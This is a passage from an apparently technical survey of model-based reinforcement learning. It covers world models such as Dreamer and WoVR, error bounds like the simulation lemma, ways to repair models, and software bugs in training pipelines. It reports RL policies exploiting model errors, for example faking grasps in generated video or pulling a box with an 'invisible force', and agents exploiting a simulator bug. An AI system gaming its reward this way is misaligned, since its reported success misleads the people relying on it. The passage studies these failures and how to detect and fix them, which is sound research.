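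For each training update, the program draws recorded sequences from the dataset, trains the model on them and uses their latent states as starting points. From each state, it runs the actor in the model, for 15 steps in Spieler and Behnke's version. These imagined rollouts consist of latent states, not images. The critic learns from the predicted rewards, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise the resulting value estimates. After every 100 updates, the agent plays an episode in the real environment with some random noise in its actions and adds the episode to the dataset.

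The value estimate for an imagined rollout combines sums of different lengths. With k predicted rewards r₁ to r_k, each sum has the form

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k·v

where v is the critic's estimate for everything that follows. Even when k is 15, most of the total can come from v. With γ = 0.99, a policy that earns 1 at every step is worth 100. The 15 predicted rewards account for about 14 of that, and the critic for the other 86. A perfect transition model would therefore not prevent an overestimate if the critic's values were inflated.

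The transition and reward models can also mislead the actor when their slopes are wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary search avoided this problem because it used only a score for each controller. The original Dreamer traces the effect of a small change in each action through the model to calculate how the predicted value would change, and adjusts the actor accordingly. In the spring example, the policy's real reward at position 3 falls by 0.85 per unit of extra distance, while the network's predicted reward rises by 0.35, so the actor would move in the wrong direction. A model with small average error can still have badly wrong slopes, because the usual loss measures only how far the predictions are from the real outcomes.

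Later versions of Dreamer have handled much harder tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and reported that it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a staged series of easier tasks. Finding a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million environment steps. The agents kept playing while they learned, so a policy that exploited an error in the model could produce the data needed to correct it.

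Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) removed that source of correction by training its agent on a fixed set of recordings and then having it practise only inside the model. The model has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress images and 1.6 billion predict what happens next. The agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training, and it used a hundredth of the data that an earlier offline agent had needed.

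Policies that only imitated the recorded players did worse in the game than policies that also practised in the model. If the agent had mainly learned to exploit false predictions, practice should have made the policy worse. Model errors were evidently not harmful enough to cancel the benefit of practice, but the better final score does not show how much of the predicted reward was real.

### False successes in robot video

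In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw predicted and actual performance diverge during training. They studied vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Such policies usually learn by copying demonstrations. Improving them through trial and error on a physical robot is slow, so Jiang and colleagues trained them in a video generator that had learned to predict what the camera would see after each movement.

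The world model, based on a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, produces a few frames at a time and uses them as the starting point for the next few. A separate image classifier gives each predicted frame a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete. An optimizer then favours movements from the rollouts that received this reward.

Jiang and colleagues define hallucination as a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes when the policy and the model interact. In one example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the robot fails when it makes the same movements. The frames look plausible, so the policy receives a false reward. The error could come from the learned video model, which might show the object in the gripper when it should have slipped, or from the learned classifier, which might mistake a near miss for a grasp.

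The model's generated video also became less accurate as rollouts grew longer, with its error on a standard measure of visual difference from recorded video rising from 0.047 at 128 frames to 0.091 at 512 frames. All three competing models that Jiang and colleagues tested had larger errors at each length. However, this measure is a poor way to detect false successes, because a gap of a few pixels between gripper and object hardly changes the picture but can determine whether a grasp succeeds.

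Most of the policy experiments used LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained the video model on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and then improved the policy inside it. The policy's success rate in the model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. They then collected 1,000 trajectories with the improved policy and used them to update the video model. The gap then narrowed, as one would expect if the policy had moved into situations that the first model predicted badly.

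On two groups of tasks, a video model trained on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more trajectories from that policy raised the rate only to 77.5%, but adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The 5-point difference suggests that much of the harm from the model's errors came from situations that the original policy rarely encountered.

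Jiang and colleagues also gave errors less time to build up by starting some rollouts near the point where the policy typically failed, so the model did not have to generate the earlier steps. Without this change, the average success rate fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. The method resembles MBPO's branching from real states, but it concentrates on the difficult part of each task.

The full method produced large improvements despite the false successes. The next table gives average success rates across four groups of LIBERO tasks. The methods started from policies trained to imitate either one demonstration of each task or the full set of demonstrations. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains in a video model, and the online method trained directly in LIBERO. All the methods used 2,500 trajectories from LIBERO for each group.

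| Training after imitation | One demonstration | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Practice in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

On the group with the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the one-demonstration policy's 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to WMPO's less reliable model. This is plausible because errors have more time to accumulate in long tasks, but the methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

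LIBERO is itself a hand-written simulator, so the tests on physical robots are important. On a Franka arm, the policy succeeded in 46 of 90 trials before training with WoVR and 72 of 90 afterwards. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, successes rose from 14 to 26 of 90. The policies clearly learned something true about the tasks from the generated video, but on the Piper they still failed in most trials.

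### A small gap on one task

Spieler and Behnke found much less sign of exploitation. Their method, Dream-MPC, uses a learned model to plan during play as well as to train the policy. At each step it generates five candidate action sequences from the policy, adjusts each one to raise its predicted value and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Planning during play gives the optimizer another chance to exploit model errors, but it also limits the damage, because Dream-MPC makes a new plan from the latest observation after every action.

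Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual rewards on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which two linked rods hang from a pivot and a motor at the joint between them must swing them upright. The agent used a Dreamer model that learned from images, without the uncertainty penalties they added elsewhere. They trained it three times from different random starting points and ran ten test episodes with each version. The differences between predicted and actual rewards were "quite small" on average, which they take as a sign that the policy may not exploit the model. They suggest that short predictions and constant replanning may explain this, and caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

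Thirty episodes can rule out large and frequent exploitation on this task, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. If a policy exploited the model in one episode out of ten, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no exploitation in 30 episodes. The small number of training runs limits the evidence more, because all ten episodes of a run use the same policy. If exploitation developed in a third of all training runs, there would be about a 30% chance that it developed in none of these three. Overestimates in some episodes can also cancel out underestimates in others when the differences are averaged.

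Results could differ on other tasks, since Acrobot has only one motor and a state described by six numbers. Dream-MPC's average score with the Dreamer model was 147 out of 1,000, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if a stronger optimizer pushed the policy towards much higher rewards.

Spieler and Behnke found larger errors in their own analysis of TD-MPC2, an agent with a different kind of learned model, on Dog Run, a simulated running dog with 38 controls and 223 numbers for its state. The agent's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. They also examined a related agent, BMPC, whose five critics can give different estimates of an action's value. Episodes in which these estimates differed more earned much less reward, with a correlation of −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 with Dream-MPC's planning. These correlations don't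 show that uncertain estimates caused the poor performance, or the reverse.

Another Dog Run test shows why underestimates can persist. Spieler and Behnke took critics from a version of TD-MPC2 that had been trained without planning and used them to evaluate episodes from BMPC's much better policy. The critics gave almost the same low value to every episode, apparently because they had never been trained on such good running. An optimizer relying on those critics would be unlikely to try the better actions, so it would not collect the data that could correct the critics. Comparing predicted and actual rewards only for the policy the optimizer chose would miss this kind of error.

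A stricter test for exploitation would hold the model fixed while the optimizer keeps improving the policy against it, and compare predicted with actual reward in each episode. The first stage of WoVR's training came close to these conditions, and a gap between predicted and actual reward appeared.

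## How much error planning tolerates, and what repairs do

Every learned model makes some errors, so trusting a policy optimized inside one requires a limit on the harm those errors can do. Reinforcement learning theory provides limits that are usually too loose to certify a real model, but they show how the harm grows with the size of the error and the number of future steps that count. They also help explain what the known repairs achieve, because each repair changes a different quantity in the formulas.

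### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma comes from Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. It compares one policy's return in two environments, such as a real system and a model of it. The return is the total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is also the largest possible return.

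Suppose the model's rewards are never wrong by more than ε_R, and its next-state probabilities are never wrong by more than δ in total variation. Total variation is the share of probability that someone would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an action really leads to state A 90% of the time and to state B 10% of the time, and the model's figures are 89% and 11%, the distance is 0.01. Then for every policy and starting state,

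|model return − real return| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The loss from reward errors grows linearly with the effective horizon, while the loss from transition errors grows with its square. This is because each step adds another chance to land in a wrong state, which can eliminate all the remaining reward.

This formula overstates the damage, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual proof adds a fresh error of δ at each step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still share, which is at least (1−δ)^t after t steps. The result is

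|model return − real return| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−δ))

No tighter bound is possible from the same quantities, because a simple pair of environments reaches this one. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a chance δ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. The table shows both bounds for δ = 0.01 when the model predicts rewards perfectly.

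| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The loss from planning can be twice the figure in the table, because the model's value estimates may be too high for the policy the optimizer chooses and too low for the best policy. With an effective horizon of 100, an error of 1% therefore leaves almost no guarantee about how well the chosen policy will perform.

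### MBPO's return bound

The lemma requires δ to hold for every state and action, including those that nobody has recorded. For MBPO, the algorithm that branches short rollouts from real states, Janner and colleagues derived a bound that starts from the average error on the data:

real return ≥ model return − [2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4·r_max·ε_π/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest reward. The model error ε_m is the average total variation between predicted and real outcomes in the states that the data-collecting policy reaches, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation between the new and old policies' action choices in any state. If a policy update raises the model return by more than the bracketed term, the real return must rise too.

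The bracket is usually very large. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, it is 598, while the maximum possible return is 100. Most of it comes from the policy shift, because the proof assumes nothing about how well the model generalizes, so the model's prediction could be completely wrong whenever the new policy acts differently from the old one.

Janner and colleagues also bounded the return of rollouts that follow the old policy in the real environment and then run the new policy in the model for k steps:

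real return ≥ branched return − 2·r_max·[γ^(k+1)·ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π/(1−γ) + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)]

A longer rollout shrinks the first two terms, because less of the return depends on the old policy, but increases the last. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 reduces the first two terms by a total of ε_π/(1−γ) and increases the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), so the first step always increases the sum. Taken literally, the formula implies that it is best never to use the model, as Janner and colleagues acknowledge.

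They avoided this problem by measuring the model's error under the new policy instead of assuming the worst. If this measured error is ε_m′, the last term becomes k·ε_m′/(1−γ) and the constant 2 in the middle term disappears. A one-step rollout then improves the guarantee whenever ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. If ε_m′ is half of ε_π and γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps. MBPO's most successful schedule on the one-legged robot never exceeded 15 steps, so the formula is a reason to use short rollouts but not a way to choose their length. MBPO doesn't subtract the bracket from the model return, so its policies lack the guarantee.

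### Reversed rankings

An optimizer can succeed with a model whose predicted returns are badly wrong. If the model overestimates every policy's return by 50, the best policy still ranks first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore calls a model exploitable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ in the real environment but less in the model. In the stiffening spring example, a push of 10 earned more than a push of 2.43 in the network but less on the real spring.

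The paper's main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, where a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. It applies to any set of policies with an open subset, meaning that the set contains at least one policy along with every policy whose probabilities are close enough to it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does or gives all of them the same return.

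The proof compares the directions in which the real return and the model return rise fastest at each policy. Both directions exist because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, the two returns must rank all policies the same way, because they are ratios of polynomials.

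A ranking of policies can be imperfect without containing a reversal. For example, a model might rank two policies as tied when one is slightly better, but never rank a worse policy above a better one. The theorem rules out this harmless kind of imperfection. It also shows that reversals still occur when the search is restricted to policies within any fixed distance of the best return, or to policies that are almost deterministic.

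The paper gives no general result for a finite list of policies. Its counterexample is a task in which three policies keep the same order under every possible transition function. This shows there is not always a safe model that ranks policies differently. But no model of this task could be exploited, so the example is no cause for alarm.

The theorem does not establish how large the reversals are or whether an optimizer would find them. Two policies whose rewards differ by only a millionth in both environments can form a reversed pair, so the theorem is compatible with the small gaps between predicted and real reward that Janner and colleagues found on Hopper.

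### The safe horizon

To exclude harmless reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if the real environment favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

Let B be Lobel and Parr's bound for a model with perfect rewards. In a reversal larger than ε, the two preferences add up to more than 2ε. But the model's value for each of the two policies is off by at most B, so the preferences add up to at most 2B. Such a reversal is therefore impossible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives H.

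With ε = 1, which is the reward from one perfect step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error δ of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Looking ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. For an effective horizon of 2,100, the length of the longest Doom episodes, δ would have to be about two in ten million.

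A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because it is a smaller fraction of the largest possible return. If a designer instead accepts reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, the same formula allows a horizon of about 12 at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001. The required accuracy then rises only in proportion to the horizon.

Shortening the horizon to fit the model also has a drawback, because it changes the task. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. Policies may then rank the same in the model as in the real environment, but only for an agent that ignores almost everything beyond the next few dozen steps.

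### Limits of the bounds

The worst case that makes H exact is rare. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its guarantee with the actual reversals in small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one pair of environments with δ = 0.64, the guarantee allowed reversals of up to 8.52, while the largest actual one was 4.35. In another, with δ = 0.81, the figures were 8.79 and 0.66. A third pair, with δ = 0.14, ranked the policies identically, but the guarantee allowed reversals of up to 5.58.

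One reason is that δ is a maximum over all states and actions, so a single bad prediction can set δ for the whole model, even if it occurs in a state that no sensible policy visits. Measuring δ is also hard. Seeing an event with a probability of 0.0001 once takes about 10,000 tries on average, and a tester would need that many for every action in every state.

The choice of distance causes more trouble for robots and springs, because total variation depends on whether two predictions coincide, not on how far apart they are. If the real system and the model are both deterministic, any mismatch makes the distance 1, even when the predicted position is wrong by a billionth of a millimetre. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps. The theorem also assumes finitely many states, but a position or a velocity can take infinitely many values.

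The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it also counts how far the probability has to move. For two deterministic models, it is the distance between their predictions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the growth of this error depends on the model's Lipschitz constant K, the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If every prediction is off by at most e, then after n steps the error is at most

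e·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

With h = 0.1 and the motor off, the explicit Euler simulator of the spring multiplies distances between states by about 1.005 at each step. A network that learns this simulator and copies each step to within a millionth is therefore wrong by at most about 130 millionths after 100 steps, though its total variation error is 1.

Under similar conditions, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a bound on the error in the return. For a policy that ignores the state, the bound reduces to L·γe/((1−γ)(1−γK)), where L is the maximum change in reward per unit of distance. If the spring's reward is its position and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.02. For a policy that reacts to the state, the bound includes another term for how sharply the policy reacts.

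This is a great improvement for smooth systems, but the formula requires γK to be below 1. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are chained, so a K of 1.1 can multiply an error nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Contact between objects makes K much larger. If a gripper grasps a handle from one position but misses it from a millimetre to the left, two almost identical states lead to very different outcomes at the moment that decides the task. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training models under a limit on K, but a model constrained to be smooth cannot represent an abrupt contact accurately.

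### One number for bugs and approximations

None of these bounds depends on where the error came from. The example that shows the safe horizon is exact has two actions. One keeps the agent in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other has probability δ of moving it to a state that gives no reward. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the better policy has a return of 11 and the worse one 10, but the model ranks them in the wrong order.

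A bug could cause this, such as a programmer swapping two columns when loading the training data. A fitting error could also cause it, because a few recordings can easily miss an event with a probability of 1%. The transition function and the largest loss would be the same in both cases, so the origin of the fault makes no difference in these formulas. In a hand-written simulator, engineers used the origin to decide whether to correct a line or refine a step.

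The origin of the error matters again when someone has to estimate its size. Janner and colleagues propose estimating ε_m from the model's loss on recordings held back from training. If the loading program swaps the columns in those recordings too, the model predicts them well, and the theorem, though still correct, is applied with an estimate of ε_m that is too low.

### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

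Shorter rollouts reduce k, the number of consecutive predictions. A fixed length is crude because the same model may be reliable for fifty steps in one region and for none in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly. Limiting rollouts doesn't correct the model's false predictions, so the policy can still exploit one that occurs within the permitted length.

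Penalties for uncertainty change the reward. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the predicted reward with

predicted reward − λ·u

where u estimates the model's uncertainty from an ensemble of networks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, published by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, stops a rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold and treats it as having reached a dead end. Both were designed for training from a fixed dataset, where the agent cannot try its policy and correct the model.

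On the stiffening spring, a strict penalty beyond position 1 would keep the policy within the recorded data, where it would earn 0.45 instead of −1.07. But the penalty works only if u is large where the model is wrong. Networks that share a training design can make the same mistake, and the penalty for it is then zero.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, also lower the reward, but train a separate network to recognize false video. Their world model follows the design of WoVR, the video generator for robot arms. To make training examples, they fed it recorded actions and compared each generated clip of eight frames with what the camera had really seen. Four measures, covering visual features, depth, motion and image quality, together gave each clip a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The network then learned to predict the score without seeing the real future. During policy training,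 the reward R for a clip with score H becomes

(1 − α·H)·R

In most experiments α was 0.3, so even a false success with the highest possible score keeps 70% of its reward, while a true failure earns nothing. The penalty mainly steers the optimizer toward believable successes over doubtful ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated clip and one faithful clip, the score ranked them correctly about 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone was correct only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, so a sharp picture is no sign of a correct prediction. A harder test would use clips from a policy trained against the score, because the scoring network is itself a learned model and the policy could learn to exploit its errors.

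The average success rate on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks rose to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never updated its world model. Most of the gain came from one group, where success rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. On another, it fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, although raising α to 1 brought it to 66.2%. On a physical G1 humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 before training in the model. Those differences could easily be due to chance. The world model stayed frozen throughout, so it still made the same false predictions afterwards.

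### Correcting the model with preferences

Other repairs reduce the model's error itself. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, do this without new recordings from the environment. They rely on the fact that people can often recognize an impossible event even if they could not demonstrate the correct one. The labeller compares two predicted transitions and picks the more realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that

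probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

matches these choices, where a and b are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two transitions.

Labellers must judge how realistic the model's predictions are. If a maze model lets the agent walk through a wall, a labeller judging success might prefer that route because it is shorter, and training would reinforce the error.

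A preference is a choice between two options, so it carries little information. Learning small puzzle worlds from scratch took about a million preferences to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore collects preferences mostly about states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. To test repairs, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of mazes on 500 transitions each, then used 1,600 preferences to correct them. On 10×10 mazes, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they chose the questions at random. On 20×20 mazes, it rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

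Corrections could also worsen predictions that had been right. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 preferences about randomly chosen states raised the model's average error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW's selection lowered it to 0.026. This advantage depends on how well disagreement predicts error. In two control tasks with continuous states, random questions gave better results than RENEW's selection when each question compared only two candidates.

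The preferences came from a program that knew the true transitions, so the experiments don't show how well human labellers would do. They also measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether a policy could still exploit the corrected model. In a deterministic maze, one confidently wrong transition makes δ equal to 1. A model that predicts 97% of transitions correctly can therefore have the same safe horizon as one that predicts 88% correctly, and an optimizer may be able to exploit even a single remaining gap in a wall.

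### Retraining on the exploit

Running the exploiting policy in the real environment shows what happens where the model is wrong. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They first recorded 16.5 hours of varied, undirected movement and trained a video world model on it. A person also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to find regions it predicted badly. The policy learned entirely inside the model, without demonstrations.

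The policy found at least two ways to cheat. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force".

They ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did not move, and added the recordings to the training data. They did seven rounds of this, which added about 4.4 hours of data in total. The first round added about 11 minutes and the fifth, the largest, added an hour. After each round, they fine-tuned the pretrained dynamics model for 3,000 updates on the original recordings and everything collected since. They also replaced the reward predictor with a newly initialized one.

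Neither exploit worked when replayed after the repair. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated demonstrations. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, lifted it in 1 of 10. All the methods had the benefit of the collected data, so these trials don't measure how much the seven rounds contributed. The result agrees with the WoVR experiments, in which recordings from the improved policy helped more than the same number from the original one.

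### Retraining compared with editing a line

Fixing the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator changes the results only for forces that used to overflow. A programmer can establish this by reading the code, without running it.

Retraining the humanoid's model could change any of its 1.4 billion weights. Amigo and colleagues could measure whether the model had learned the new recordings, but they couldn't tell directly how far the correction extends, for example to a different box or a hand approaching from the other side. Mixing in the original recordings protects earlier predictions only in situations those recordings cover.

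The stiffening spring shows how a successful repair can do damage elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter tries the push of 10 that exploited the model on the real spring, and records only the position where the weight settles, 3.93. After retraining, the network predicts the pull there correctly and joins this point to the older data with a straight line. The exploit is gone, because the best policy in the new model is a push of 1.1, which earns 0.45 both in the model and on the real spring.

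But at position 2, the predicted pull used to be too weak by 0.4 and is now too strong by 1.3. The model predicts a reward of only about 0.22 for the policy that is actually best, a push of 2.43, so it still ranks two policies in the wrong order. Because the policy now stays at position 1, it will never collect the readings that could correct this. Recording the weight's whole path to 3.93 would have prevented the problem, but an engineer would have to know that before choosing what to record.

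Checking that an exploit is gone takes several tests, and each can miss something. Replaying the old movements in the new model shows whether the same trick still works, but not whether a variation would. Training a new policy from scratch and comparing its predicted and real rewards is a stronger test, though the retrained spring model would pass it. A longer search or a different optimizer may still find an exploit that the first search missed. An engineer could also check generated videos of the box against a rule, such as that the box must not move unless something touches it. But the model produces only images, so a program would first have to recognize contact in them, probably with another learned network.

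Retraining also requires running the bad policy in the real world. When the humanoid did this, its hand closed on empty air. For the aircraft brakes, it would have meant landing a heavy bomber with a controller that applies enormous force, whereas Feldt could correct the overflow without a landing.

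## Coding mistakes that survive around a learned model

Feldt could fix his brake simulator by editing a line of code because a programmer had written that line. Programmers also write most of the software around a learned model, including the programs that record data, train the network, compute rewards, and decide when a rollout ends. The argument that every exploit is a fitting error applies only to the model's weights, so these programs can still have ordinary bugs.

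### Recording and labelling

Recorded data have a short specification: each row should hold a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. Suppose the explicit Euler spring simulator, with h = 0.1, supplies the data, and the motor gives a new random push at every step, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct rule for the velocity is

v_new = v − 0.1·q + 0.1·u

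Suppose the program that loads the file pairs each transition with the push from the previous step. That push has already had its effect on v and carries no information about the current push. The best fit therefore gives u a coefficient of 0, as if the motor did nothing, and the network's average squared error for the velocity is 0.01. Random errors of 0.1 in the recorded new velocities would produce the same loss, so an engineer looking only at the loss could easily blame the sensor.

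*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar mistake in the released software for the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts how a four-legged robot called ANYmal D moves, so that policies can train inside it. Each row of the released recording holds a state and the joint commands that produced it. The evaluation program gave the model the previous row's commands instead. This raised the measured error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps, with no clear difference from 100 steps on. The model itself was unaffected because the training program pairs states and commands correctly.

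The same recording joins ten episodes of 20 seconds each, but the column that should mark the end of an episode is zero throughout, so 352 of the 9,961 training windows run across a join, where the robot jumps from the end of one episode to the start of the next. This breaks the specification, but in 32 comparisons Singh found no model that the false windows had made measurably worse. Nine were better, perhaps because a little false data keeps a network from fitting its recordings too closely. The audit shows that such mistakes reach released software, but it is one person's work on one simulated robot, so it doesn't show how common they are.

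Programs that clean the data can also introduce faults. Some simulator runs crash or become unstable, and Jakeman and colleagues want modellers to document whether they removed these runs or filled in the missing data. If a loading program silently drops every crashed run, the dataset will have gaps in the conditions where the system is most likely to fail. The network's poor predictions there would look like ordinary extrapolation errors.

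### Bugs copied from a simulator

A simulator used as a training source has its own specification, consisting of the equations and the algorithm for solving them. Its bugs can enter the training data, and a network that fits the data well will then reproduce them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers learned to exploit a bug in the physics simulator by "surfing" on boxes to get past the hiders' forts. A network trained on recordings of those games would probably learn to predict that agents can surf on boxes.

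There seems to be no documented case of a learned model copying a known simulator bug and passing it on to a policy, so this example is invented, based on the overflow in Feldt's brake simulator. Suppose the stress on the aircraft should equal the braking force, but the program returns 0 for any force above 1,000. An engineer records 10,000 runs with forces spread evenly between 0 and 1,200, and about 1,670 of them contain a false zero. A large enough network learns that stress rises with force up to 1,000 and then drops to zero. Its predictions match held-out runs from the same simulator almost everywhere. An optimizer set to find strong braking with little stress picks a force of 1,200, which could tear a real aircraft apart.

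This network has almost no fitting error relative to its training source, because it is large enough, it has plenty of data, its training has finished, and the chosen force lies inside the recorded range. More data usually fixes a fitting error, but more runs of this simulator would contain more false zeros. That counts against a defender of the original argument who calls the data's misrepresentation of the real aircraft a fitting error. An engineer who knows the faulty line also knows exactly which recordings to replace. The effective repair is to correct the overflow, rerun every recording with a force above 1,000, and train again.

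A network may not reproduce every fault in its source. If the recorded forces had stopped at 900, the training data would not have included the overflow. The network might well have continued the rising line and correctly predicted a stress of 1,200 at a force of 1,200. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) gives a real example of a model that is more accurate than its source, though the source's faults are approximation errors rather than bugs. It fits a simple model, built in the form of one numerical method, to data from numerical solvers. The model reproduces that method exactly when trained on its data, but when trained on data from a different method, it comes closer to the exact solution than the training data does over a range of wave frequencies. The form of the model happened to cancel some of the solver's error, which may not happen in practical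 cases. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) reports that models trained to stand in for climate simulators generally do reproduce the simulators' biases.

The training data also comes from one particular version of a simulator. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the MuJoCo version made a significant difference in attempts to replicate published results. A network trained on recordings from an old version keeps that version's behaviour after the developers change the simulator.

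A common defence against simulator errors is to vary the simulator's settings during training. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) did this to stop an optimizer from exploiting one slightly wrong set of physical parameters, and their policies worked on real systems without further training. The method suits errors that vary with the settings, but it would not remove the overflow, because every version of the brake simulator would run the same faulty line, whatever the aircraft's mass.

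### The training program

The training program should implement a stated loss function and a stated method for reducing it. Singh found a loss in the Robotic World Model's code that could not do its apparent job. Each network predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the next state, and σ is meant to describe the randomness of the robot's motion. During training, the program draws a random sample from this distribution and squares its distance from the recorded value y. On average, the result is

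(μ − y)² + σ²

The loss is smallest when σ is zero, however random the motion is. To confirm this, Singh trained the network on artificial data with a known amount of noise, and the predicted σ was 22 times too small. With another loss, which the same code offered but did not use, σ came within 2% of the true level. The mistake had little effect on the robot's policies, because the reward penalty used the disagreement between networks instead of σ. But the tiny σ was not evidence that the robot moves predictably.

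Most training programs also rely on a deep-learning framework, a shared library such as TensorFlow or PyTorch that supplies layers, gradients and optimizers. Its documentation describes what each function should compute, so a departure from it is a bug even if nobody can say what the final weights should be. Many such bugs are silent, meaning they produce wrong results without a crash or an error message. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, TensorFlow's main programming interface, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. About 30% were wrong calculations and 21% were wrongly applied settings. Their most severe class, for bugs that change a model's results, included 13 of the calculation bugs and 6 bugs in saving or reloading models.

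In one case, a user set the optimizer's learning rate to zero, which should have frozen the model. The program ignored the setting and kept changing the model's only weight, from 0.90 to almost zero. In a world model, the same bug might prevent training from converging, and the resulting error would look just like the optimization error of a correct program.

Another report concerned a small model, with two outputs and four examples, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Tambon and colleagues attribute this to changed weights. But the printed loss stayed at zero after reloading, which could not happen if half the predictions were wrong, so the bug may have been in the accuracy calculation rather than the model.

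Users had noticed the 77 bugs and developers had fixed them, so the study cannot show how many others remain. Training curves are unlikely to reveal the rest. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), a program with a silent bug had a loss that stayed close to that of a correct program for many training steps.

### MBPO on a second set of tasks

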